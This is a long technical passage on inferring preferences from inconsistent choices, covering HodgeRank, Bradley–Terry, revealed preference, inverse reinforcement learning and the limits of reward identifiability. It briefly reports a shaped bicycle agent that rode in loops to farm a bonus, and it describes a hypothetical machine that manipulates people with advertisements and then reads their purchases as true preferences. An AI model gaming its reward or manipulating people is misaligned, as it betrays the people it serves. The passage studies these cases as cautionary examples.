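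Okahara and colleagues also criticise a 2023 model by Spearing and colleagues, which measures intransitivity as the distance from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, because that fit is itself biased when preferences are cyclic. In the canteen example, however many more choices the employee made in the same proportions, the Bradley–Terry utilities would stay at 0.42, 0 and −0.42 rather than approach the gradient part's 0.60, 0 and −0.60.

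In simulations, the new model recovered all the parts accurately, and its uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should. Okahara and colleagues then applied it to two records of dominance contests between animals, where it separated the cycles that the measured features could explain from those they could not. Only the simulations test whether the split is right, because nobody knows the true flows between the animals.

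The model also gives the probability that the agent's preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. We can illustrate this for the employee with a much simpler calculation. Suppose that, before seeing any choices, we consider every probability of choosing A over B equally likely, and likewise for the other two pairs. The chance that the three true majorities form a cycle is then 25%, and it rises to about 52% after we see the thirty choices. A prior that favoured small cyclic parts would give a lower figure.

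Since a ranking may not exist, Okahara and colleagues propose reporting only preferences whose direction is certain enough. The simple calculation gives a 99% probability that the employee really tends to choose A over B, but only 73% for B over C and for C over A. If we want no more than 5% of the reported preferences to be wrong on average, we can report that the employee prefers A to B, but not a preference between C and either of them.

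## The methods compared on the same choices

Every method that works without prices has now produced a result for the canteen employee, and the results disagree.

| Method | Result for the thirty choices | Choices contradicted | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, or maximum-entropy IRL with one-step paths | A 0.42, C 0, B −0.42 | 13 | 2 |
| HodgeRank on log-odds | A 0.60, C 0, B −0.60 | 13 | 2 |
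| HodgeRank on differences in proportions | A 0.20, C 0, B −0.20 | 13 | 2 |
| Deletion, Kemeny's rule or the swaps index | A, B, C or C, A, B | 11 | 1 |
| A context effect in one comparison | A, B, C or C, A, B or B, C, A | 11, 11 or 17 | 1 |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | No ranking | – | – |

### Why totals can overrule a majority

The Bradley–Terry model and HodgeRank both combine each lunch's results into one total. A leads B by eight choices and trails C by two, so it is six ahead overall. B is six behind and C breaks even, so the ranking is A, C, B. Deletion only has to break the cycle, which it can do by overruling either of the two weak majorities, without adding up each lunch's results.

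When three options are compared equally often and the majority preferences form a cycle, HodgeRank subtracts the average lead from each lead, which reverses any preference whose lead is below the average. The employee's leads are 8, 2 and 2, with an average of 4, so two of the preferences reverse. If the employee had chosen C over A eight times instead of six, the leads would be 8, 2 and 6, and only the preference for B over C would reverse. Bradley–Terry, HodgeRank and deletion would then all return the ranking C, A, B.

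Programs that play the board game Go produced a cycle much like the employee's. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) looked at two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, estimate Bradley–Terry utilities by adjusting both players' ratings after each game. When fitted to these games, the ratings picked the wrong favourite in the two closer pairings. With two extra numbers per program to describe the cyclic part, the model predicted all three favourites correctly. A model with more numbers to adjust will usually fit better, but the result still suggests that anyone who only wants to predict choices should keep the cyclic part.

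Ranking options by total margin can contradict the majorities even when the majorities contain no cycle. Zwicker (2018) gives an example with 28 ballots on four options in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*. Option a leads b by 4, c by 4 and d by 12. Option b leads c by 8, and both b and c lead d by 28. The majorities rank the options a, b, c, d, but the total margins are 20 for a, 32 for b, 16 for c and −68 for d, which puts b first. Option b leads a by 3 in the gradient part, but a leads b by 7 in the cyclic part, which gives a its actual lead of 4. Zwicker calls this a hidden cycle because it appears only after the gradient part is removed.

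Which option should come first depends on what a lead measures. If a large lead means that an option is much better, option b's huge lead over d counts in b's favour. If a lead shows only which of two options is better, option a should come first because it beats every other option.

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes a four-player game, also without cycles, in which Elo ratings put the third player above the second even though the second usually beats the third. Transforming the winning probabilities before fitting the ratings restored the correct order.

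### When Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank disagree

The Bradley–Terry fit and HodgeRank on log-odds are both unaffected by circular preferences, but they measure them in different units. When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't change if the number of choices shifts equally at each step around a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, while the HodgeRank fit doesn't change if the log-odds shift equally.

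The difference has no effect if the log-odds have no curl. As Balduzzi and colleagues show, the Bradley–Terry model then reproduces every proportion exactly, and its utilities are the same as HodgeRank's.

When the choices contain curl, Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank on log-odds can rank options differently even if every pair comes up equally often. Suppose another employee faces each pair twenty times and chooses A over B 19 times, C over A 12 times and C over B 16 times. C has 28 wins and A has 27, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks C first. HodgeRank ranks A first, with a utility of 0.85 to C's 0.60, because of the lopsided result between A and B. Going from 18 wins to 19 out of 20 raises the log-odds by 0.75, while going from 10 to 11 raises them by 0.20. Log-odds near the extremes are also the least reliable, since one slip changes them so much, but HodgeRank gives them the same weight as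 the rest. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, fitting that model makes better use of the data. HodgeRank on differences in proportions avoids this problem, and with equal numbers of comparisons it always gives the same order as Bradley–Terry.

The methods can also disagree when some pairs are offered more often than others. Suppose the canteen offers B and C thirty times and the other pairs ten times each, while the original employee's proportions stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model now ranks B above C by 0.06, and HodgeRank ranks C above B by 0.02. Both margins are tiny, but the Bradley–Terry ranking has changed even though the employee's preferences have not.

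Collecting more data does not solve this problem. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the true log-odds are not a gradient, at least two schedules of comparisons lead to different ratings in the long run. Each schedule that links all the options has a single final set of ratings, but whoever chooses the schedule can affect those ratings. Their analysis also helps explain why ratings may never settle if the schedule depends on the ratings, as when a website shows people the two options with the closest ratings.

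A missing pair is the extreme case. If the canteen never offers C with A, the remaining log-odds put A 2.20 above B and B 0.41 above C, so the ranking is A, B, C. If it never offers B with C, the ranking is C, A, B, and if it never offers A with B, the ranking is B, C, A. Blaming the cycle on a context effect in one comparison gives the same three rankings, because either way the researcher disregards that comparison. Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank agree exactly here, and both fit perfectly, because the two remaining comparisons form no loop and so can't be inconsistent. With more options, some loops usually remain when a pair is missing, and the methods can disagree again.

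Balduzzi and colleagues point out a related weakness, that adding copies of an opponent can inflate the rating of a player who beats it. Suppose the canteen serves six nearly identical versions of lunch C and again offers every pair ten times. Comparisons with C now far outnumber those between A and B, and Bradley–Terry, HodgeRank and deletion all rank the lunches B, C, A. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which isn't affected by copies. It is based on a game in which two players each pick an option, and it scores every option against the mixture the players would use in equilibrium. In the employee's cycle, however, all three lunches do equally well against that mixture, so Nash averaging leaves them tied.

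### What each family needs and returns

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | Revealed preference | Curl removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Behaviour, a model of how actions lead to states, and a model of the planner | Purchases with prices, or choices from menus | A strength for each compared pair, or an arrow at every state |
| Assumption about error | A particular kind of noise or bias | None for the basic test; repairs assume that errors are few or cheap | The cyclic part is error, and several small corrections are better than one large one |
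| Result | A reward function, sometimes with probabilities | A test result, an index and, for some indices, a ranking or utility function | A utility function and a cyclic part |
| Computation | Usually repeated planning, which is slow in large environments | Fast for Afriat's index; potentially very slow for Varian's index and deletion | Fast for the utilities; much slower for separating curl flow from harmonic flow |
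| Uniqueness | Usually many reward functions fit | Rankings can tie, and many utility functions fit | One answer up to a constant, after the researcher chooses weights and units |
| Strength of preference | Comes from how reliably the agent chooses, mixed up with carelessness | Mostly order only; some indices measure waste in money | The researcher has to supply it |
| Amount of inconsistency | Needs a separate check of the model | Reported by the index | Reported as the size of the cyclic part |

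IRL's lack of a measure of inconsistency is a serious drawback. A researcher who fits only a Boltzmann model to the employee's choices gets a sensible-looking set of utilities and no sign that the majorities form a cycle. With HodgeRank, the researcher would at least see that 58% of the squared flow is cyclic, and with deletion, that eleven choices don't fit. Either number would reveal the inconsistency, though not whether it comes from chance or a stable cycle.

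The cyclic part also explains the differences in computing time. Zwicker shows that without it, Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as Borda's count, so a computer can find the ranking quickly. Hidden cycles can make it hard to sort options into three or more ordered groups, even when the majorities themselves form a ranking.

Sorting options into two groups is always fast, because the cyclic part doesn't affect the result. A researcher who only needs to separate better options from worse ones can therefore avoid much of the disagreement between methods. On the employee's record, the best split puts A in the top group and B in the bottom one, and C fits equally well in either. The two tied rankings from deletion also both put A above B.

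### An agent that circles for ever

In sequential behaviour, an agent that goes in circles may be doing what it wants, but all these comparisons treat a cycle as a defect.

The walker on the path around the lake would always rather be a little farther anticlockwise. Suppose the path has three benches, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in that direction. At each step she can walk to the next bench either way or stay where she is. Her reward is 1 for an anticlockwise move, −1 for a clockwise move and 0 for staying. No step can earn more than 1, so walking anticlockwise forever is her best policy. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, her total reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

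IRL can explain her behaviour with this reward function and a perfect planner. Curl removal instead gives every bench the same utility, because she prefers bench 2 to bench 1, bench 3 to bench 2 and bench 1 to bench 3, all equally strongly. A machine that tried to help her by maximising that utility would do equally well by leaving her on one bench or moving her to another.

The error is attaching value only to benches, because circling is better than every alternative only if the move itself is rewarded. If rewards depended only on where she was, and one bench had a higher reward than the others, she would do best to stay there. If all three had the same reward, she would have no reason to walk rather than sit.

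### Potential shaping

Rewards for moves can also have a gradient part, but its role is the opposite of its role in curl removal. The idea comes from reward shaping, in which programmers add bonuses to a reward function to help a machine learn faster. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a bicycle that received a bonus for progress towards its goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again and again.

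Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never changes which policies are best. The programmer gives each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a path of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount. They cancel, so the bonuses add up to

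γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero on a path that never ends, so the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does.

Suppose the walker's benches have potentials of 0, 5 and 2. With γ = 0.9, she gets a bonus of 4.5 for walking from bench 1 to bench 2, −3.2 for going on to bench 3 and −2 for returning to bench 1. With discounting, a full lap from bench 1 adds 4.5 − 0.9 × 3.2 − 0.81 × 2 = 0. She gains nothing by stopping at bench 2 either, because she loses 0.5 for each step she stays there, and over time the discounted losses add up to the 4.5 she gained by arriving.

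Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that only bonuses that come from a potential are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. Any other kind can change it, unless the programmer knows more about how actions lead to states. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that the bonus is a discounted version of a gradient. It defines curl by comparing two-step routes with the same start and end. The walker earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by going from bench 1 to bench 3 through bench 2, and −1 by taking one step clockwise to bench 3 and waiting there. The difference of 2.9 is the curl for this pair of routes, and it would be zero if her reward were a gradient.

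They also strengthen the result about safe bonuses by showing that it holds even when the programmer can rule out many environments. For example, a programmer may know that an agent moves on a grid and can't jump across it, but not know where the walls are. A bonus from a bounded potential is still the only one that never changes the best policies, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states.

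On a finite set of states, Jenner and colleagues split any reward function into a gradient and a part with no divergence. With equal weights, a part has no divergence if, at every state, the rewards for all moves out add up to γ times the sum of the rewards for all moves in. At each of the walker's benches, both sums are 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so her reward has no gradient part. The researcher must choose the weights, and Jenner and colleagues warn that in a continuous space even "equal" weights depend on how they describe the states and actions. Changing the units on Alice's plane of cars caused a similar problem.

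To compare reward functions, Jenner and colleagues keep the divergence-free part and discard the gradient, which is the reverse of curl removal. One researcher might infer that the walker's three anticlockwise moves earn 1 each, while another infers rewards of 5.5, −2.2 and −1. If the second reward function is the first with the bonuses from potentials of 0, 5 and 2 added to every possible move, removing the gradient parts makes the two identical.

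An observer who saw only the walker's best policies could not have told these reward functions apart, which is one reason IRL seldom has a unique answer. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe every change to a reward function that preserves the best policies in a given environment. They also explain in general why combining behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity.

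The two procedures do opposite things because they suit decisions of different lengths. A canteen choice takes one step, and the employee chooses only where to end up, so a utility function over the lunches captures everything consistent about the choice. On a long discounted walk, where the walker ends up hardly matters. With the potentials above, finishing at bench 2 adds 4.5 after one step but only 0.03 after fifty. Applying curl removal to the reward function of an endless task would therefore discard the part that determines the best policy and keep the part that has no effect on it.

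### Cycles over states and cycles over histories

Linda Linsefors made a similar objection in a comment on Aird's post. She argued that if the arrows show how an agent wants to move between states of the world, there is nothing wrong with wanting to move in a circle or a spiral, so the curl should not be removed. If the options are entire histories of the world, a circular preference is inconsistent and the curl should be removed, though she wondered what a vector field over histories would be.

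The walker's example supports the first half of the objection. Her total discounted reward assigns a number to every possible walk, so her preferences among walks are complete and transitive, even though her arrows between benches go in a circle. No reward function could explain cyclic preferences among walks, such as preferring a lap to a rest, a rest to a half-lap and a half-lap to a lap.

Linsefors's question about the vector field has a fairly simple answer when there are finitely many histories. Each history can be a point on a graph, with an edge flow between each pair the agent has compared, and HodgeRank can find the closest utility function. The practical difficulty is the number of histories. With three possible moves at each step, the walker has 59,049 ten-step walks from any bench, which form about 1.7 billion pairs. A researcher would therefore have to assume some structure,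 such as IRL's assumption that utility is a sum of rewards over steps.

Some circles may still be harmful despite her objection. The recruit who paid the dean $20 for each of three swaps also returned to where she started. If she enjoys changing contracts, she got something she wanted for her money. If she cares only about her contract and her money, she would have been better off keeping contract A. An observer can't tell which is true from the trades alone, but could offer her all three swaps as a package that leaves her with the same contract and $60 less. The walker would gladly accept a full lap as a package. If the recruit refuses her package but keeps accepting the swaps one by one, her choices don't fit any fixed preference over complete histories.

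Such a test is necessary because rewards for moves can explain almost any behavior. Any fixed policy is optimal for a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Explaining the recruit's trades this way would be as easy as making Erna's choices consistent by describing the fruit in more detail, and as uninformative without independent evidence about what the recruit enjoys.

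Linsefors also had a personal reason for thinking of values as arrows. When she is sad, she cares only about becoming happy again, and when she is happy, she cares about truth and other people's well-being. Each want seems to her to point in a direction from her current state, and she doubts that she has any global values behind them. But arrows that change with her mood need not contain a cycle. Aird's agent, who turns towards wealth as security rises, has arrows that change from place to place and still has a utility function. To find out whether Linsefors has a utility function, an observer would need to include her mood in each state and then check whether the arrows add up to zero around every loop.

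### Which method suits which inconsistency

If the agent has a stable ranking and its inconsistencies are random slips, the Bradley–Terry model or a Boltzmann version of IRL is the natural choice, preferably with every pair compared equally often. If the distribution of errors is uncertain, deletion or the swaps index is safer because it assumes less about them. For purchases with prices, Afriat's and Varian's indices measure the size of mistakes in money, which is useful if cheap mistakes should count less than expensive ones.

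Only a model of the planner that includes delay can identify and explain a reversal over time. The woman who switched from $100 to $110 when both were a month away chose from two separate pairs of options. If a researcher treats all four offers as different options, the woman's choices contain no cycle, so deletion removes nothing and HodgeRank finds no cyclic part. HodgeRank also can't compare the immediate offers with the distant ones.

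HodgeRank is best suited to a stable cycle among one-off options, provided that the researcher reports the cyclic part along with the utilities. Jiang and colleagues stress that such a cycle need not be an error, since even one person who judges options by several criteria can produce it. The person who chose among boxes of Christmas ornaments produced a cycle this way. If the researcher can change the context of the choices, a model of context effects may both measure and explain the cycle. When the agent moves in a circle, IRL with rewards for moves is the better starting point, and the researcher can use the package offer to test its explanation.

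The smoker who wants to quit shows none of these patterns. Her choices are consistent, so every method that uses only her choices will rank smoking first unless the researcher already assumes that she is biased.

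## What observed behaviour cannot settle

The smoker is one case of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't rule out any reward function from an agent's behaviour alone, even if the observer knows everything the agent would ever do.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly how an agent's environment works and which action the agent takes in every state. Watching for longer is then no use, because the observer can already predict every action. What remains is to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the agent's policy π:

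p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof uses the planner p that produces π for every reward function. If the canteen employee picks lunches purely out of habit, they would make the same thirty choices whether they love lunch A, hate it or don't care.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on the employee's behalf. The regret of a policy is the gap between the total reward it earns and the most that any policy could earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy π a helper follows, some reward function R gives it at least half of the largest possible regret:

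max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

Let M be the widest gap, under any one reward function, between the best and worst totals that policies can earn. Suppose the helper's policy falls short of the best total by g under the reward function with that gap. Under the negative of that reward function, best and worst change places, so the same policy falls short by M − g. Both reward functions fit the observed behaviour, so the helper can't rule out either of them. Since either g or M − g must be at least M/2, the helper's worst-case shortfall is at least M/2. This bound doesn't show how likely the worst case is.

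### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores its reward function looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer a simpler hypothesis that fits the data equally well. A standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Under a typical simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability.

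Armstrong and Mindermann answer with three pairs that fit any policy and are all very simple, given the policy.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else |

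In the smoker's case, she might want nothing and act from habit, she might want exactly the cigarettes she smokes, or she might hate exactly those cigarettes and always do what she hates most.

If a planner and a reward function fit the policy, we can turn any program that describes them into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. Building any of the three pairs in the table from the policy also takes only a few instructions. If all these instructions add up to c bits, each of the three pairs is at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

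The true reward function has another simple rival, its own negative. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does. For a perfect planner, the reversal amounts to searching for the smallest total instead of the largest, and a program for one search need be no longer than a program for the other.

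These proofs depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the code "0" and every rival needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, which they define as those where the extra instructions are short. There is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable, but designing one to favour the true pair would require already knowing which pair is true.

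The size of c matters too, because if each bit halves the probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less probable. Being close to the simplest pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the three pairs in the table are the most probable. To show that a simplicity prior would favour them, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that any pair people would find reasonable, with biases that people recognise as biases, is considerably more complex. They conjecture this and argue for it, but don't prove it.

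One argument is that a reasonable pair has to contain the exact size of every bias. In a well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in a 1984 study, and when Slovic and Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles, some changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore have to specify whose judgement it follows, and when. Finally, people have long searched for a simple way to separate wants from errors and have not found one.

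The argument from disagreement is the most persuasive. The others are weaker because the policy already contains the size of each effect, so a reasonable pair only has to add which effects are errors, and because a failed search is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours an answer that nobody would accept. Even if it is false, the reversed pair is still a problem, because simplicity gives no clear reason to prefer the true reward function to its negative.

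Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time might not penalise the planner that takes the highest immediate reward. That planner seems slow because it has to run the policy once for every possible action to find the one worth 1, but a planner that can read the reward function's program could extract the policy and run it once. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because each of the three pairs has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that acts from habit in some states and takes the highest immediate reward in others.

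Another suggestion is to derive a planner by treating people's biases as the best use of limited minds in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard to work out, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for.

Yet people infer what others want every day, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer what someone wants.

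### The planner inside each method

Every method in the three families makes such an assumption. The Boltzmann model assumes that β is positive. If β were −1 and the signs of the canteen employee's fitted utilities were reversed, the model would predict exactly the same choices, but B would be the employee's favourite lunch even though they pick it least often.

Under deletion, a ranking that contradicts eleven of the thirty choices beats its reverse, which contradicts nineteen. This is sensible only if the employee chooses well more often than not. HodgeRank assumes that the errors at each lunch cancel out. Without that assumption, other utilities could produce the same log-odds.

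None of the consistency checks can detect an agent that always prefers the worse option. Suppose another canteen customer gets a utility of 1 from A, 0 from B and −1 from C, and prefers the worse lunch in each pair by the difference in utility. The flows are −1 for A over B, −1 for B over C and 2 for C over A. They add up to zero, so there is no curl, and HodgeRank returns −1, 0 and 1, which are the customer's utilities with the signs reversed. Similarly, if an agent's arrows on a plane are −∇u, they form the gradient of −u and so have no curl.

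A shopper like this can also pass GARP. Suppose a shopper buys only cigarettes and whisky, and each packet does 1 unit of harm and each bottle does 2. If he always buys the most harmful basket his budget allows, his purchases maximise packets plus twice the number of bottles, so they satisfy GARP and have an Afriat index of 1. GARP does catch some shoppers who choose badly. It caught the one who bought the worst basket that used up her budget because her real preference was for more of both goods. It can't catch a shopper who would be better off with less, because revealed-preference theory assumes that more is better.

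Few people would take the reversed interpretation of the employee seriously, because it conflicts with what they already believe about people. The thirty choices fit both interpretations equally well.

### When the planner is known exactly

Even with a correct model of an agent's bias, an observer may be unable to infer the agent's reward function from its behaviour precisely enough to give good advice. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this for hyperbolic discounting and many other kinds of discounting.

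In Skalse and Abate's example, someone can buy a gym membership or go home. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. At the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. A naive agent buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy. They add a resolute agent, which keeps to its original plan and exercises.

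Now change the rewards as follows.

| Step | Original reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Going home at once | 0 | 0 |

The plan to exercise is still worth 19 − 56/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. At the gym, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home (−41 against −40). All three agents therefore behave as before. But an adviser who thinks delay shouldn't count would add up the rewards without discounting. The plan to exercise then totals 13 with the original rewards and −7 with the changed ones, so the adviser would recommend the gym in the first case and going home at once in the second. The adviser couldn't learn which advice is right by watching the agent in this setting, however long they watched.

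Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment where the agent must stop after a limited number of steps. Let d(t) be the weight the agent gives to a reward t steps away, and suppose the adviser uses exponential discounting with factor γ. Unless d(1)/d(0) = γ, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under the adviser's discounting. In the gym example d(1)/d(0) is one half, so the problem arises unless γ is also one half.

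The changed rewards look odd, since few people enjoy buying a membership and suffer when they leave the gym. A researcher could exclude them by allowing rewards only for certain outcomes, as Evans and colleagues did when they gave Alice rewards only for eating at particular places. But that restriction is an assumption about the reward function that doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

### When the planner is slightly wrong

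A false assumption about the planner would matter less if small errors in the assumption led to only small errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited. In their framework, a planner g maps the agent's true reward function R* to its behaviour. A researcher who assumes a different planner f finds a reward function R′ that satisfies f(R′) = g(R*).

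The Boltzmann model does fairly well. It recovers the right best policies if the agent takes every action with some positive probability and is most likely to take the best ones:

argmax over a of π(a | s) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a).

But we can recover how the agent ranks all policies, including those that are not best, only if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, apart from the value of β. Suppose someone choosing among the three lunches takes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The Boltzmann utilities are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, so B is better than a coin toss between A and C, which averages 0.90. If the person instead chooses each lunch with probability proportional to its utility, the utilities could be 6, 3 and 1. The coin toss then averages 3.5 and is better than B, although A is still the best lunch.

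A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors. Maximum causal entropy IRL, Ziebart's later method, recovers the full ranking of policies only if its sole error is the weight it puts on randomness. None of the three models can guarantee finding the best policies if the researcher uses the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities for what each action leads to.

These results don't distinguish tiny errors in the reward function from huge ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the size of the error. The method removes the parts of each reward function that can't affect how it ranks policies, such as bonuses that come from a potential, then rescales what is left to length 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the distance between their rescaled versions.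 It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward function that far from the true one is nearly unrelated to it.

Even a very small error in the discount factor can cause an error of 0.5. Suppose a commuter can go straight home or go by way of a shop, and her choices, modelled as Boltzmann with β = 1, show that the detour is worth 1 more to her than going straight home. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 could explain this with rewards of 0 for going straight home, −181 for going to the shop and 200 for going home from it, because −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1. If her discount factor is really 0.9, those rewards make the detour worth −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1, so the inferred reward function implies that she should go straight home.

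A researcher can add a bonus derived from a potential to a reward without changing behaviour under the assumed discount factor γ₁. If the agent's real discount factor is γ₂, a potential of x at a state changes the value of going there by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, and x can be arbitrarily large. Wrong transition probabilities have the same effect. An action with a 50% chance of earning 100 and a 50% chance of losing 100 is worth nothing on average, but it is worth 2 if the chance of earning 100 is 51%.

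Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their reward functions are 1 apart, the maximum possible distance. Distinguishing either person's choices from flips of a fair coin would take roughly 160,000 choices. Skalse and Abate prove that every planner whose policy changes continuously with the rewards has this problem. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size doesn't solve it, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of bonuses that don't affect behaviour.

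### How much these worst cases matter

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also begin with a worst case, showing that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations there is a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. But they construct this demonstrator by changing the model's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, which no natural bias would do.

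They then prove a positive result under an extra condition. Let θ be the numbers that define the reward function, θ* their true values and θ′ the inferred ones. If the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ (roughly, a single hump with no flat stretches), then

average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × the average divergence between the real and assumed policies.

Here c measures how sharply the hump curves, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A better model of the person then tightens the limit on the error.

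That guarantee can be very weak. Hong and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the bound is about 11. The divergence is only 1.6 when a person always takes the same action and the model predicts random choice, so the bound doesn't rule out even an error that large.

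Their experiments are more encouraging than this figure. On three small grids, simulated agents could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer reward of 1. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. Some agents underestimated this chance and others were short-sighted. In a game where players land a spacecraft, some simulated pilots misjudged the engines' power and others had not finished learning. In every case, small errors in the model went with small errors in the inferred reward.

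Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour, then mixed its policy with a near-optimal one to create a series of increasingly accurate models of the players. The inferred reward improved steadily as the models became more accurate. But the series moved straight towards the policy that generated the data, and a researcher refining a psychological theory has no guarantee of moving in the right direction.

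Skalse and Abate criticise the positive theorem for measuring the distance between reward functions by their raw numbers. Doubling every reward can produce a distant reward function with the same preferences, and two reward functions with opposite preferences are close together if their values are tiny. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true.

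The concavity condition rules out the kind of ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit. If two different reward functions produced identical behaviour, the condition would make every action more probable under their average than under either one. The probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The theorem therefore applies only when the researcher already knows enough about the form of the reward function to exclude such pairs. In the experiments, the only unknown was one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad.

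The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A slightly wrong planner does little harm when a researcher is estimating one unknown number, but it can reverse the conclusion when any reward function is possible. Inferring what a person values is much closer to the second case. Chan and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered, even though their observers had only 64 reward functions to choose from.

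### Evidence that narrows the gap

Watching an agent in several environments removes some of the ambiguity. If the commuter's trip could end at the shop, a reward of −181 for going there would keep her away, so a single visit would be strong evidence against that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that observing optimal behaviour under all possible transition rules determines the reward function except for its zero and scale. But Skalse and Abate show that a reward function inferred in only one environment can lead to the wrong actions in another with different transition rules, even if the model of the agent is exactly right.

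Observing the agent in more environments can't rule out a reversed planner with a negated reward, however, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) holds in every environment. The extra observations can also introduce new errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a machine that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases fit that conclusion, but they also fit a planner that works normally until someone manipulates it.

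Tasks with known rewards provide evidence about the planner. If a chess player who wants to win mostly chooses good moves, her planner isn't reversed, at least in chess. Shah and colleagues used known rewards to learn their simulated agents' planners. With people, this works only if they adopt the goal they are given and plan the same way in other settings, and someone who thinks ten moves ahead in chess may still smoke on impulse.

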